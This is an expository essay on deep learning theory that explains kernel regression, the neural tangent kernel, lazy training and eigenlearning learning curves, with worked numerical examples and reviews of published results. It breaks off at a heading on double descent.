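# Is a New Theory of Deep Learning Needed? What Kernel and Infinite-Width Analyses Explain About Training, and What They Miss

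## What is to be explained, and what a kernel method is

Deep learning, the part of machine learning that trains large neural networks on data, produced today's image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots. Its practice is far ahead of its theory. Engineers still find most training methods by trial and error, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede in the otherwise optimistic *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

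The theory is most complete for one idealised case, in which the layers of a network grow very wide under one standard choice of scaling. Training the network then gives the same result as kernel regression, a much older method that mathematicians can analyse in detail. Researchers disagree about how much this case explains about the networks people use in practice.

### Networks, training and error

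A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. In the simplest useful kind, each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies every input number by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output is then a weighted sum of what the neurons computed:

f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + … + aₘhₘ(x)

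The quantities h₁(x), …, hₘ(x) are the network's features for the input x, and the number of neurons m is its width. A deep network stacks several such layers, each taking the previous layer's features as input.

A network with a single hidden layer can have more than a million parameters. An image of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours gives 2,352 input numbers. If the hidden layer has width 512, each of its neurons has 2,352 weights and a constant, so the layer has 1,204,736 parameters. Ten outputs, one for each kind of object in the images, add 5,130 more.

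Training starts with initialisation, which sets the network's parameters to random values. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels, for instance by adding up squared differences. Gradient descent works out, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased, and moves each one a small step the other way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent, and training takes thousands of steps or more. Anyone training a network can record every parameter and gradient. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty for theory to complexity, since millions of parameters affect one another at every step.

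Training error is the share of the training examples that the trained network gets wrong. True error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. Researchers estimate it by the test error, the error rate on held-out examples. The generalisation gap is the difference between true error and training error.

### Networks that can memorise

Statisticians long expected a model with far more parameters than examples to overfit, that is, to reproduce accidents of its training set and then do badly on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how far networks could fit such accidents. They trained ordinary networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with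 the same settings. Random labels have no relation to the images for a network to learn, so one might have expected training to stall.

It did not. The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly when Zhang and colleagues trained it without regularisers, which are techniques added to discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
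|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three plain layers of width 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One plain layer of width 512 | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Guessing among ten classes scores 10 per cent, so the networks in the last column had learned only the training set. On the larger ImageNet dataset, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network also fitted 95.2 per cent of random labels. When trained on the true labels, again without regularisers, the same network classified 59.8 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

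Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why this is awkward for classical learning theory. That theory considers the set of functions a learning method might return and the set's capacity, which is roughly how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, then with enough examples the training error is probably close to the true error for every function in the set at once, whatever the source of the data. A smaller capacity requires fewer examples.

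Gradient descent brought the training error on random labels to zero or near zero, so the set of functions it can reach is more than a small part of what a million parameters can express. With ten classes, the true error on random labels has to be about 90 per cent, and if the reachable set were small, the training error would have been close to 90 per cent too.

This does not contradict the classical theorems, which concern guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. A very flexible method can lack such a guarantee and still do well on photographs of cats and ships. But simplicity in the classical sense cannot explain why networks predict well. The small Inception network had the same size and training settings in both runs, so neither alone can explain the difference between 86 and 10 per cent. Explaining it also requires considering the labels and which of the many functions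 that fit the training set gradient descent finds.

Networks also differ in how well they predict. All four in the table were trained on the same photographs and fit the true labels perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranges from about 50 to about 86 per cent. The plain networks have a generalisation gap of nearly 50 percentage points. An adequate theory would have to explain this spread, as well as why any of the networks beats guessing.

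More recently, Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, compared the functions that networks learn. They trained sets of 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random initialisation. Networks trained on true labels largely agreed about new images. Networks trained on the same random labels agreed almost perfectly about the training images, but on new ones they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. So different initialisations lead to similar functions when the labels carry a pattern, but the initialisation determines the predictions on new images when the labels are random.

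Even when a network purely memorises, it does not learn each example independently. Attri and Guth found that, with the batch size and learning rate held constant, a network needed to see each randomly labelled image fewer times to memorise it when the training set was larger. The same was true when they replaced the photographs with random pixels. They offer no mechanism for this.

### Kernel regression on two examples

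A kernel is a function K(x, z) that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel method's prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. Kernel regression chooses the weights so that the prediction for every training example equals its label.

Suppose each input is a single number, and let similarity halve with every unit of distance, so that K(x, z) = 2^(−|x − z|). This is a version of the Laplacian kernel, a standard choice; the equally common Gaussian kernel falls off with the square of the distance. There are two training examples: the input 0 has the label 5, and the input 1 has the label 1. Each input has similarity 1 to itself and ½ to the other. The weights c₁ and c₂ must therefore satisfy

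c₁ + ½c₂ = 5
½c₁ + c₂ = 1

which gives c₁ = 6 and c₂ = −2. The second weight is negative although its label is positive, because the first example already contributes 3 at the input 1 and the second has to cancel 2 of it.

For a new input, 2, the similarity is ¼ to the first example and ½ to the second, so the prediction is 6 × ¼ − 2 × ½ = 0.5. At the input 10, the same sum gives about 0.002, because this kernel's predictions are close to zero far from all the data. With 50,000 examples, the same procedure involves solving 50,000 equations in 50,000 unknowns. It needs no random start or gradient descent, and the equations have exactly one solution, provided the kernel is of the standard "positive definite" kind and no input occurs twice.

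Kernel regression can fit any labels, so the puzzle about networks arises for it too. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, fitted kernel methods exactly to six real data sets and found that they predicted well on new examples. On handwritten digits, a Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes through the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones; on photographs of house numbers, it needed 8 and 21. Even with 80 per cent of the digit labels randomly corrupted, a kernel that fitted every label still classified new digits well above chance. Belkin and colleagues concluded that depth probably has little to do with why a model can fit its training data exactly and still predict well, and that theorists should understand this in kernels before attempting it in deep networks. The shared behaviour makes kernels a sensible place to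 begin, though it does not establish that the cause is the same in both.

### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

Every kernel has a set of basic patterns, called its eigenfunctions, which can be shown in full for the two-example case. Any pair of labels is the sum of a shared part, with the same value for both examples, and an opposed part, with opposite values. For example, the labels (5, 1) are the sum of (3, 3) and (2, −2). Applying the similarities 1 and ½ to the shared pattern (1, 1) gives (1½, 1½), which is the same pattern multiplied by 1½. Applying them to the opposed pattern (1, −1) gives (½, −½), which is that pattern multiplied by ½. The multipliers 1½ and ½ are the eigenvalues.

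Gradient descent can also fit the examples gradually, without solving the equations outright, and the eigenvalues then determine how fast each part of the error shrinks. With a learning rate of ½, on a loss of half the summed squared errors, each step leaves a quarter of the shared part of the error and three quarters of the opposed part. Starting from predictions of zero, three steps give about 4.11 and 1.80. Their average is nearly right (2.95 against 3), but their difference is still too small (2.3 against 4). Because the inputs are similar, a change that raises one prediction also raises the other, which speeds up fitting what the examples have in common and slows down fitting what separates them.

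The same idea extends from two points to all possible inputs. Suppose we replace a function's value at each input with an average of its values everywhere, weighted by similarity to that input. An eigenfunction is a function that this averaging only multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of ten points spaced evenly on a circle, which has ten eigenfunctions. One is constant, and the others are waves that complete from one to five cycles around the circle. If similarity halves with distance, the slow waves have the larger eigenvalues, because averaging hardly changes them, while the neighbouring ups and downs of a fast wave cancel.

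Kernel regression also needs fewer training examples to learn patterns with large eigenvalues, as Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) showed in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*. A kernel therefore suits a task when most of what there is to learn lies in the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

No kernel can suit every task. Simon and colleagues used each pattern in a complete set as the target in turn and scored how much of it kernel regression recovered, from 0 to 1. They proved that when the regression fits the training data exactly, the scores always add up to the number of training examples. A kernel that scores higher on one pattern must therefore score lower on the others combined.

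### Fixed and learned features

Every kernel corresponds to a list of features. The similarity K(x, z) is the inner product of the feature lists of x and z, meaning the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The list may be infinitely long, as it is for the Laplacian kernel, but the method never has to write it out. Kernel regression amounts to weighting the features so that their weighted sum fits the training labels, using the weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that fit.

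If the hidden neurons in the network f(x) = a₁h₁(x) + … + aₘhₘ(x) stay at their random initial weights and only a₁, …, aₘ are trained, the result is a kernel method whose features are fixed before the training labels are used. If the neurons' own weights are trained as well, h₁, …, hₘ change in response to the data, and so does the network's measure of similarity. For example, if an input has a thousand numbers and only one affects the label, a distance-based kernel still compares all thousand, whereas a network can increase its weights on the one that matters.

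Fixed features can work well. Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels and got 46 per cent of the test images wrong. When they first passed the images through 32,000 random, untrained convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors, the error fell to 17 per cent. The small Inception network, with all its layers trained and also without regularisers, got about 14 per cent wrong. On that one small data set, a good choice of fixed features closed most of the gap between a crude kernel and a trained network. Small weights were a poor sign of good features. On handwritten digits, a change of features that halved the error nearly doubled the size of the fitted weights.

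"Feature learning" has no agreed definition. Simon and colleagues (2026) list finding a formal one among the open problems. They report agreement only that, at a minimum, the hidden neurons' values on a given example must change from their values at initialisation. This is a weak criterion, since features can change without becoming more useful.

### The question in two parts

A theory that explains how training determines performance must start from what the engineer controls (the architecture, initialisation, learning rule and data) and predict a test error that an experiment can check. Its predictions must differ between true and random labels, and between a convolutional network and a plain one. Simon and colleagues also want a single account of the training process, the hidden features and the final weights, with explicit limits on where it applies. Others would look for the explanation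 elsewhere, for instance in a preference for simple functions. Researchers disagree about whether the theory must also follow the features as they change, and whether it must track the differences between random initialisations.

The kernel account replaces the network with a fixed similarity function called the tangent kernel. The architecture and its initialisation determine this kernel, and training becomes a calculation like the one above with 6 and −2.

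## How training a very wide network turns into kernel regression

Take the network with one hidden layer again, write N for its width, and divide the output by √N:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ(x)

The symbol Σⱼ means a sum over all N neurons. The network's initial weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The terms of the sum therefore have random signs and largely cancel, so their total is typically of size √N rather than N. Most of the kernel account follows from dividing this sum by √N, which keeps the output's size at about 1 whether the layer has a hundred neurons or a million.

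### The network before training

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent random terms is approximately Gaussian. Radford Neal applied this to neural networks in work published in 1996. If the width N is infinite, the network's output at a given input is exactly Gaussian over random draws of the weights, and its outputs at several inputs are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian process is a random function with this property.

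The mean and covariance completely determine a Gaussian process. Here the mean is zero, and the covariance measures how the outputs at two inputs x and z vary together across random draws. For this network, the covariance is the average of h(x)h(z) over random neurons. It measures how similar the two inputs are, so it is a kernel.

The average has a simple formula for ReLU neurons without bias terms and inputs of length 1. The network's output has variance 0.5 at every input. The covariance between its outputs at two inputs is about 0.16 if the inputs are perpendicular and 0 if they point in opposite directions, because any neuron that is active on one of two opposite inputs outputs zero on the other.

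Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, credit the result to Neal and others and prove it for deep networks one layer at a time. Suppose the totals entering one layer's neurons are Gaussian with a known covariance. The covariance in the next layer is then an average over very many independent neurons, so it settles on a fixed value. The next layer's totals are therefore Gaussian too, and the same formula gives their covariance.

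None of this involves training, but this covariance is also the kernel when gradient descent adjusts only the output weights (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*). The case in which every weight moves is harder.

### The tangent kernel

Gradient descent changes parameters, but what one wants to know is how the outputs change. The chain rule of calculus connects the two. Call the parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and let the loss be half the summed squared errors on the training examples. If the steps are very small, training becomes a continuous motion in which each parameter moves at a speed given by the slope of the loss:

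dθₚ/dt = −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ

Here i runs over the training examples. The output at any input x changes because all the parameters change, so its speed is a sum over parameters:

df(x)/dt = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · dθₚ/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

K(x, z) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(z)/∂θₚ

Under this tangent kernel K, two inputs are similar if small parameter changes that raise the output at one also raise it at the other. Each training example shifts the output at every input in proportion to the example's current error and its similarity to that input. For the training examples, the equation simplifies to df/dt = −K(f − y).

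The equation is exact for a network of any width, but it is nearly useless in this form. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three reasons. K is a sum over all the parameters, which number in the trillions for the strongest models. It depends on the current parameters, so it changes throughout training. It is also random, because the parameters are initialised randomly.

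Great width removes the first and third difficulties together. For the network with one hidden layer, the tangent kernel is a sum of two parts:

- the average over neurons of hⱼ(x)hⱼ(z), which comes from the output weights;
- the inner product of x and z, multiplied by the average of aⱼ² over all neurons, where a neuron counts as zero unless it is active on both inputs. This part comes from the hidden weights.

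Both are averages over N independent neurons, so as N grows they settle on fixed numbers. The first part is the Gaussian-process covariance from before. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, gives the total for inputs of length 1 whose inner product is t:

K = [2t(π − arccos t) + √(1 − t²)] / 2π

An input has similarity 1 to itself, 0.47 to an input 60 degrees away, and 0.16 to one at right angles. Jacot and colleagues derived a similar formula for deeper networks, computed layer by layer. It depends on the depth, the activation function and the scale of the initial parameters, but not on the training labels.

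### Why the kernel stays put

That leaves the change over time. Suppose that training has to raise the output at some input by 1, that only the output weights move, and that the features have a typical size of 1. With N = 10,000, the factor 1/√N is 0.01, so the output has a slope of about 0.01 with respect to each output weight. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, and a movement of about 0.01 per weight is enough. Each neuron's contribution to the output then changes by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the 10,000 changes, all in the same direction, add up to 1.

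| Width N | Change in each output weight | Change in each neuron's contribution | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The weights started at a size of about 1, so at width 10,000 each has moved by about 1 per cent. The slope for a hidden weight contains the same factor of 0.01, so the hidden weights move similarly little and the features h₁, …, h_N hardly change.

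The tangent kernel is built from these features and the squares of the output weights, so none of its terms changes by more than a few per cent. Most of these changes also cancel, because each has the sign of its neuron's output weight, which is negative as often as positive. Widening the network therefore makes the kernel's drift small. The output still moves by 1 because gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, so the effects of the weight changes on the output add up.

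Experiments support this. Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As the width N increased, the relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank as 1/√N. The relative change in the middle layers' weights shrank as 1/N, and the kernel's change shrank at close to 1/N. Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel before and after 200 steps of training. It had visibly grown at width 500 but was almost unchanged at width 10,000.

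If the slopes of the output hardly change, then the network is almost equal to its straight-line approximation around the initial parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σₚ (θₚ − θ₀ₚ) · ∂f(x; θ₀)/∂θₚ

This step is called linearisation. The right-hand side is a kernel method whose fixed features are the initial slopes, one for every parameter of the network. The approximation is linear in the parameters, but it can be as curved a function of the input x as the original network.

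### Where training ends up

When K is constant, the equation df/dt = −K(f − y) has an exact solution. The component of the initial error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks by the factor e^(−λt). This is the continuous version of the three gradient descent steps on two examples worked out earlier.

After unlimited time the network fits every training label, and its prediction at a new input x is

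f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ)

where f₀ is the random function the network computed before training. The numbers cᵢ solve the equations of kernel regression, but for the labels yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) and not for the yᵢ themselves. In the example with labels 5 and 1, the kernel weights were 6 and −2. If an untrained network happened to output 0.4 and −0.2 at those two inputs, training would have to supply only 4.6 and 1.2, and the weights would be about 5.33 and −1.47.

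An infinitely wide network therefore performs kernel regression on the difference between the targets and its random initial output, so the popular statement that the network "is" kernel regression is slightly inaccurate. Away from the training data, some of the initial output remains after training, which makes predictions differ between initialisations. Subtracting the initial output removes this remainder, as does creating the neurons in pairs with equal hidden weights and opposite output weights, so that the network starts at exactly zero.

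Researchers can use the formula to compute what training would do without training the network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists this among the main uses of the tangent kernel, since it lets researchers compare architectures at infinite width.

### The conditions, and the guarantee on training error

Jacot and colleagues proved their theorem for fully connected networks under these conditions:

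- The depth and the training set stay fixed while the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity, one layer after another.
- Each layer carries the 1/√width factor, with initial parameters of size about 1.
- The neurons' response function is smooth, which excludes the usual one that cuts off at zero. They thought this condition a convenience of the proof, and used the usual function in their own experiments.
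- Training is continuous, as if the learning rate were infinitely small, and it runs for a period over which the total push on the outputs stays bounded.

Lee and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions for squared loss. They let all the layers widen together and allowed steps of finite size, provided the learning rate stays below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the kernel on the training examples. For the two-example kernel, with eigenvalues ½ and 1½, the limit is 1. At a rate of 1.5, each step would multiply the shared part of the error by −1.25, so training would diverge.

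This learning rate assumes that the 1/√N factors appear explicitly in the network's formula. Engineers usually make the initial weights small instead. The same theory then applies only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the network widens.

Under these conditions, Lee and colleagues proved that the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most a constant times 1/√N throughout training, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The constant depends on the data, so the training set has to stay fixed. In their experiments, the gap grew with the number of training examples, though widening the network could offset this. A network wide enough for 128 images of digits may therefore be far too narrow for 50,000 photographs.

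What the theorem then guarantees about training error takes one line. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training examples. From df/dt = −K(f − y),

d/dt ½‖f − y‖² = −(f − y)ᵀK(f − y) ≤ −λ‖f − y‖²

so the summed squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt). For the two-example kernel λ is ½, and by time 10 less than a twenty-thousandth of the initial squared error remains. This is a strong result for a deep network, whose loss is a complicated function of its parameters with, in principle, many places for gradient descent to get stuck.

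This requires λ to be positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is when the inputs are distinct and all have the same length, and the response function is not a polynomial. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) extends the result to inputs of varying length and to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output.

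The bound does not depend on the labels, so a wide enough network is guaranteed to fit even random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had found in practice. This guarantee alone implies nothing about test error.

### Output scale

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the term "lazy training" for any training in which a model stays close to its linearisation. They argued that the underlying cause is the scale of the model's output, not the network's width.

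Lazy training, in which the tangent kernel barely changes, can occur even in a model with a single parameter. Suppose f = α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1, where its output is 0, and is trained until its output is 1. Its tangent kernel is the square of its slope, (2αw)². If α = 1, the parameter has to move from 1 to about 1.41, and the kernel doubles from 4 to 8. If α = 100, the parameter only has to reach about 1.005, and the kernel rises by 1 per cent, from 40,000 to 40,400.

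Chizat and colleagues generalized this into a criterion for squared loss, which is the distance from the initial output to the target, multiplied by the model's curvature and divided by the square of its slope. If the result is much smaller than 1, the loss can fall a long way before the slope changes appreciably. In the example, the result is 1/(2α), which is 0.5 for the first model and 0.005 for the second.

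They then proved that nearly any smooth model can be made lazy in this way. If its output starts at zero, the gap between the model and its linearisation over a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α. With squared loss and enough parameters to fit any labels, the bound holds however long training runs.

Whether widening a network makes its training lazy depends on the factor that multiplies its output. For a network with one hidden layer of width N and an output multiplier α(N), the criterion is at most of order 1/√N + 1/(N·α(N)). With a multiplier of 1/√N, both terms vanish as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. With a multiplier of 1/N, the second term stays at 1, and the features can keep moving at any width.

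Lee and colleagues had stressed that linear behaviour appears in the standard parameterisation as well as in Jacot's, and concluded that width is responsible. The two positions are compatible because both parameterisations give the output a 1/√N scale, and at that scale wider networks train more lazily.

Simon and colleagues (2026) show this at a fixed width by reproducing a test from Chizat's paper. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons defined the correct answers for inputs of two numbers each, and a "student" with 200 hidden neurons learned to match it. The student's output was a sum over its neurons multiplied by α/200, and only α differed between the two runs.

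With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew considerably, and their directions turned until they clustered around those of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. The kernel scaling, 1/√200, is about 0.07. The lazy run (α = 30) used a multiplier of 0.15, about twice that, and the α = 0.1 run used 0.0005, about 140 times smaller than the kernel scaling.

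The original used a student with 20 neurons and 15 training points, and varied the size of the initial weights instead. This has the same effect, because doubling every weight in such a network quadruples its output. Both of the original runs brought the training loss close to zero, but their test losses differed. With inputs of 100 numbers, 1,000 training examples and 50 neurons, the test loss rose with the initial scale until it levelled off at exactly the value for the linearised model.

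Chizat and colleagues also found that training can take a very long time to reach the guaranteed fit. They trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with eight times the usual number of channels and the output scaled up by 10⁷. When they stopped, this lazy network classified 61.0 per cent of its training images correctly, compared with 99.9 per cent for the same network trained normally. They attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues are so much smaller than others that the corresponding parts of the error hardly shrink in a practical amount of training time.

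### Does the equivalence last for all training times?

Jacot's theorem covers only a bounded stretch of training, but for squared loss, if the conditions hold, a wide network stays close to its kernel however long it trains. Lee's bound holds uniformly over all training times. *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel* (2023) contains a proof for deep networks that also holds uniformly over inputs in a bounded region, and *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) extends this kind of result to networks whose initial output is not zero. The errors shrink exponentially, so their total effect on the weights over training is finite, and in a wide network the weights move only slightly.

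Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, concluded that the equivalence "does not hold well in practice". They rederive the kernel for one and two hidden layers, including the added constants, but prove nothing about training time, so their paper does not refute these theorems. They also describe the random kernel as converging when training time goes to infinity, whereas in Jacot's theorem the width goes to infinity.

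The evidence is a simulation in which Liu and colleagues generated 1,000 examples, each with 15 input numbers, from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the tangent kernel. They trained on two thirds of the examples and repeated this 50 times. Networks of width 10,000 had a typical test error of 0.207 with one hidden layer and 0.192 with two, compared with about 0.063 for kernel regression with the matching kernels.

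The threefold gap at that width does not show that the kernel changed during training. The networks trained for a fixed 3,000 or 6,000 passes at a small learning rate, so they may not have fit the patterns with small eigenvalues, which would also produce a gap. The random initial function would produce one too, because a single trained network retains it and plain kernel regression lacks it.

Liu and colleagues also found that the covariance kernel of an untrained network predicted as well as the tangent kernel. Kernel regression with that covariance uses the training labels and corresponds to training only the output layer. They overlooked this when they reasoned that, since untrained networks have learned nothing, the result would be impossible if the theorem were true.

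The equivalence breaks down over long training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, as Yu and colleagues proved for two classes. The gradient from an example with output f in favour of its correct class is scaled by 1/(1 + e^f), which is never zero, so the outputs keep growing as training continues. If the kernel stayed close to its frozen value throughout, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above some positive number, and the parameters would have to grow without limit. But a kernel computed from such parameters cannot stay frozen. At any finite width, the kernel on the training examples therefore ends up differing from its infinite-width limit by an amount that does not depend on the width.

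How soon this matters is less clear. By the earlier estimate, each weight in a network of width 10,000 moves by about 0.01 for every unit of change in the output, so the weights would change by as much as their initial size by the time the output reached 100. With a single training example, the gradient shrinks so fast that the output grows only like the logarithm of time, and reaching 100 would take about e¹⁰⁰ units of time. But real training sets contain similar inputs with different labels, which the network can separate only by moving its weights much further. Yu and colleagues report that experiments on handwritten digits agree with their theorem, and Lee and colleagues had already found that their linear approximation got much worse late in training with this loss. A wide enough network still follows its kernel for any fixed training time, but a network of any fixed width eventually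 stops following it when trained with cross-entropy.

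## What fixed-kernel theory predicts about test error

A wide network trained to convergence with squared loss computes the kernel-regression solution, plus a term left over from its random initial output. For kernel regression, a short set of equations gives the learning curve, which is the average test error (mean squared error, not the share of misclassified examples) at every number of training examples. Peter Sollich worked out much of the mathematics for Gaussian processes around 2000. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, rederived it with networks in mind and split the error into contributions from each eigenfunction of the kernel.

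### The equations

The equations use the kernel's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … and the coefficients v₁, v₂, …, which give the amount of each eigenfunction in the target function. They also use the variance ε² of any random noise in the labels. The regression may include a ridge δ, a number added to every training example's similarity to itself. In the two-example case above, a ridge would turn the first equation into (1 + δ)c₁ + ½c₂ = 5. A positive ridge keeps the regression from fitting the labels exactly.

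For n training examples, one first finds the positive number κ (kappa) that satisfies

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

Each eigenfunction then gets a score between 0 and 1,

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

and the scores determine the error:

test error = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²]

Simon and colleagues present the result in this form in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. Lᵢ is the score they call learnability. The scores sum to n, the number of training examples, when the fit is exact. With δ = 0, the first equation enforces that sum. Raising κ lowers every score, so only one value of κ makes them add up to n.

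An eigenfunction whose eigenvalue equals κ has a score of ½. Kernel regression recovers eigenfunctions with eigenvalues far above κ almost completely and those with eigenvalues far below it hardly at all. κ falls as the number of training examples grows. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, also derived κ and called it the signal capture threshold.

The bracket in the last equation is the sum of the noise and the part of the target that the regression fails to recover. The factor in front, which Simon and colleagues call the overfitting coefficient, is at least 1. It measures how much the regression increases the error by fitting accidents of the particular training set. If the labels were pure noise of variance 1, the test error would equal this coefficient.

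The derivations differ, but all of them need an approximation. Bordelon and colleagues worked out what happens when one example joins the training set, then got the same answer by a method from statistical physics. Simon and colleagues used little more than linear algebra and the fixed sum of scores. The usual approximation treats the eigenfunctions' values at a random input as independent Gaussian numbers, although they are not independent. For example, if the input is a single number x, one eigenfunction may be close to x and another close to x² − 1, so the first determines the second.

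The equations are exact only in a limit where the number of examples and the number of eigenfunctions with similar eigenvalues grow in proportion. No realistic problem meets this condition, but the equations still work well in practice. Simon and colleagues found that the predictions agreed well with both regression on the tangent kernel and trained networks with four hidden layers of width 500. The tasks included distinguishing two classes of handwritten digits and two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs. In one of these experiments, they varied the width and found that the agreement held down to 20 neurons per layer.

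### One learning curve, calculated

Suppose a kernel has one eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01, with no ridge or noise. At κ = 0.01, the strong eigenfunction has a score of 1/1.01, about 0.99, and each weak one has a score of ½. The scores sum to 50.99, so κ = 0.01 corresponds to about 51 training examples. The squared scores sum to about 25.98, so the overfitting coefficient is 50.99/25.01, or about 2.04.

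If the target is the strong eigenfunction, the test error is 2.04 × (1 − 0.99)², about 0.0002. If it is a weak one, the error is 2.04 × ¼, about 0.51. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1 in both cases. The same calculation at other values of κ gives the rest of the curve.

| Examples | κ | Overfitting coefficient | Error, strong target | Error, weak target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
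| 2 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.21 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| 51 | 0.01 | 2.04 | 0.0002 | 0.51 |
| 92 | 0.001 | 11.1 | 0.00001 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 102 | 0.000001 | 0.010 |

Both error columns use the same kernel and training inputs, so the theory captures how error depends on the labels, which a model's size could not explain.

The first entry in the last column is a higher test error than with no data. With two examples, the regression attributes most of the signal in the labels to the strong eigenfunction, which the target does not contain. Simon and colleagues showed that, without a ridge, the error initially rises as examples are added for every eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is below Σλ²/(2Σλ), which is about 0.25 here.

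### Simple patterns first

Ten examples are enough to recover the strong eigenfunction but almost useless for the weak ones. This ordering by eigenvalue is called spectral bias. Bordelon and colleagues stated that an additional example removes a larger percentage of the remaining error from eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues. For common kernels, this means smooth patterns are learned first, as with the waves on the circle.

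The ordering is sharpest when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in a high dimension d and the kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs, as the tangent kernel of a fully connected network does on a sphere. The eigenfunctions then form groups by polynomial degree, and Bordelon and colleagues showed that the kernel learns these groups in stages. With a number of examples proportional to d, it is learning only the linear part of the target. The quadratic part needs a number proportional to d², and the cubic part d³. For inputs of 100 numbers, the three stages need hundreds, thousands and hundreds of thousands of examples. Some functions that are simple to write down, such as whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, are impractical to learn with such kernels.

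The scores follow the same S-shaped curve for every kernel and task when plotted against the logarithm of the eigenvalue, and adding examples only shifts the curve along that axis. Physicists have long known this curve as the probability that a particle occupies an energy level in a Fermi gas, a standard model of electrons. Simon and colleagues worked out the correspondence in detail.

They also used the equations to explain the deep bootstrap, an effect that Nakkiran and colleagues found in ordinary networks in 2020. Up to a certain point in training, networks trained on small and large data sets have nearly the same test error at the same step. Stopping training early has nearly the same effect as a ridge, with n/δ corresponding to the training time. When that time is short, the term δ/κ dominates the first equation, so κ is close to δ/n, whatever n is.

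In the worked example, with a training time of 10, κ is 0.105 for 200 examples and 0.1005 for 2,000, and the error on a weak target is 0.84 and 0.83, respectively. The size of the training set begins to matter only after κ reaches the lowest value that the number of examples allows. Simon and colleagues reproduced the effect in a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and found curves of the same shape in kernel regression on handwritten digits. Because the models and data differ, the resemblance supports the explanation but doesn't test it on the network itself.

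### Double descent

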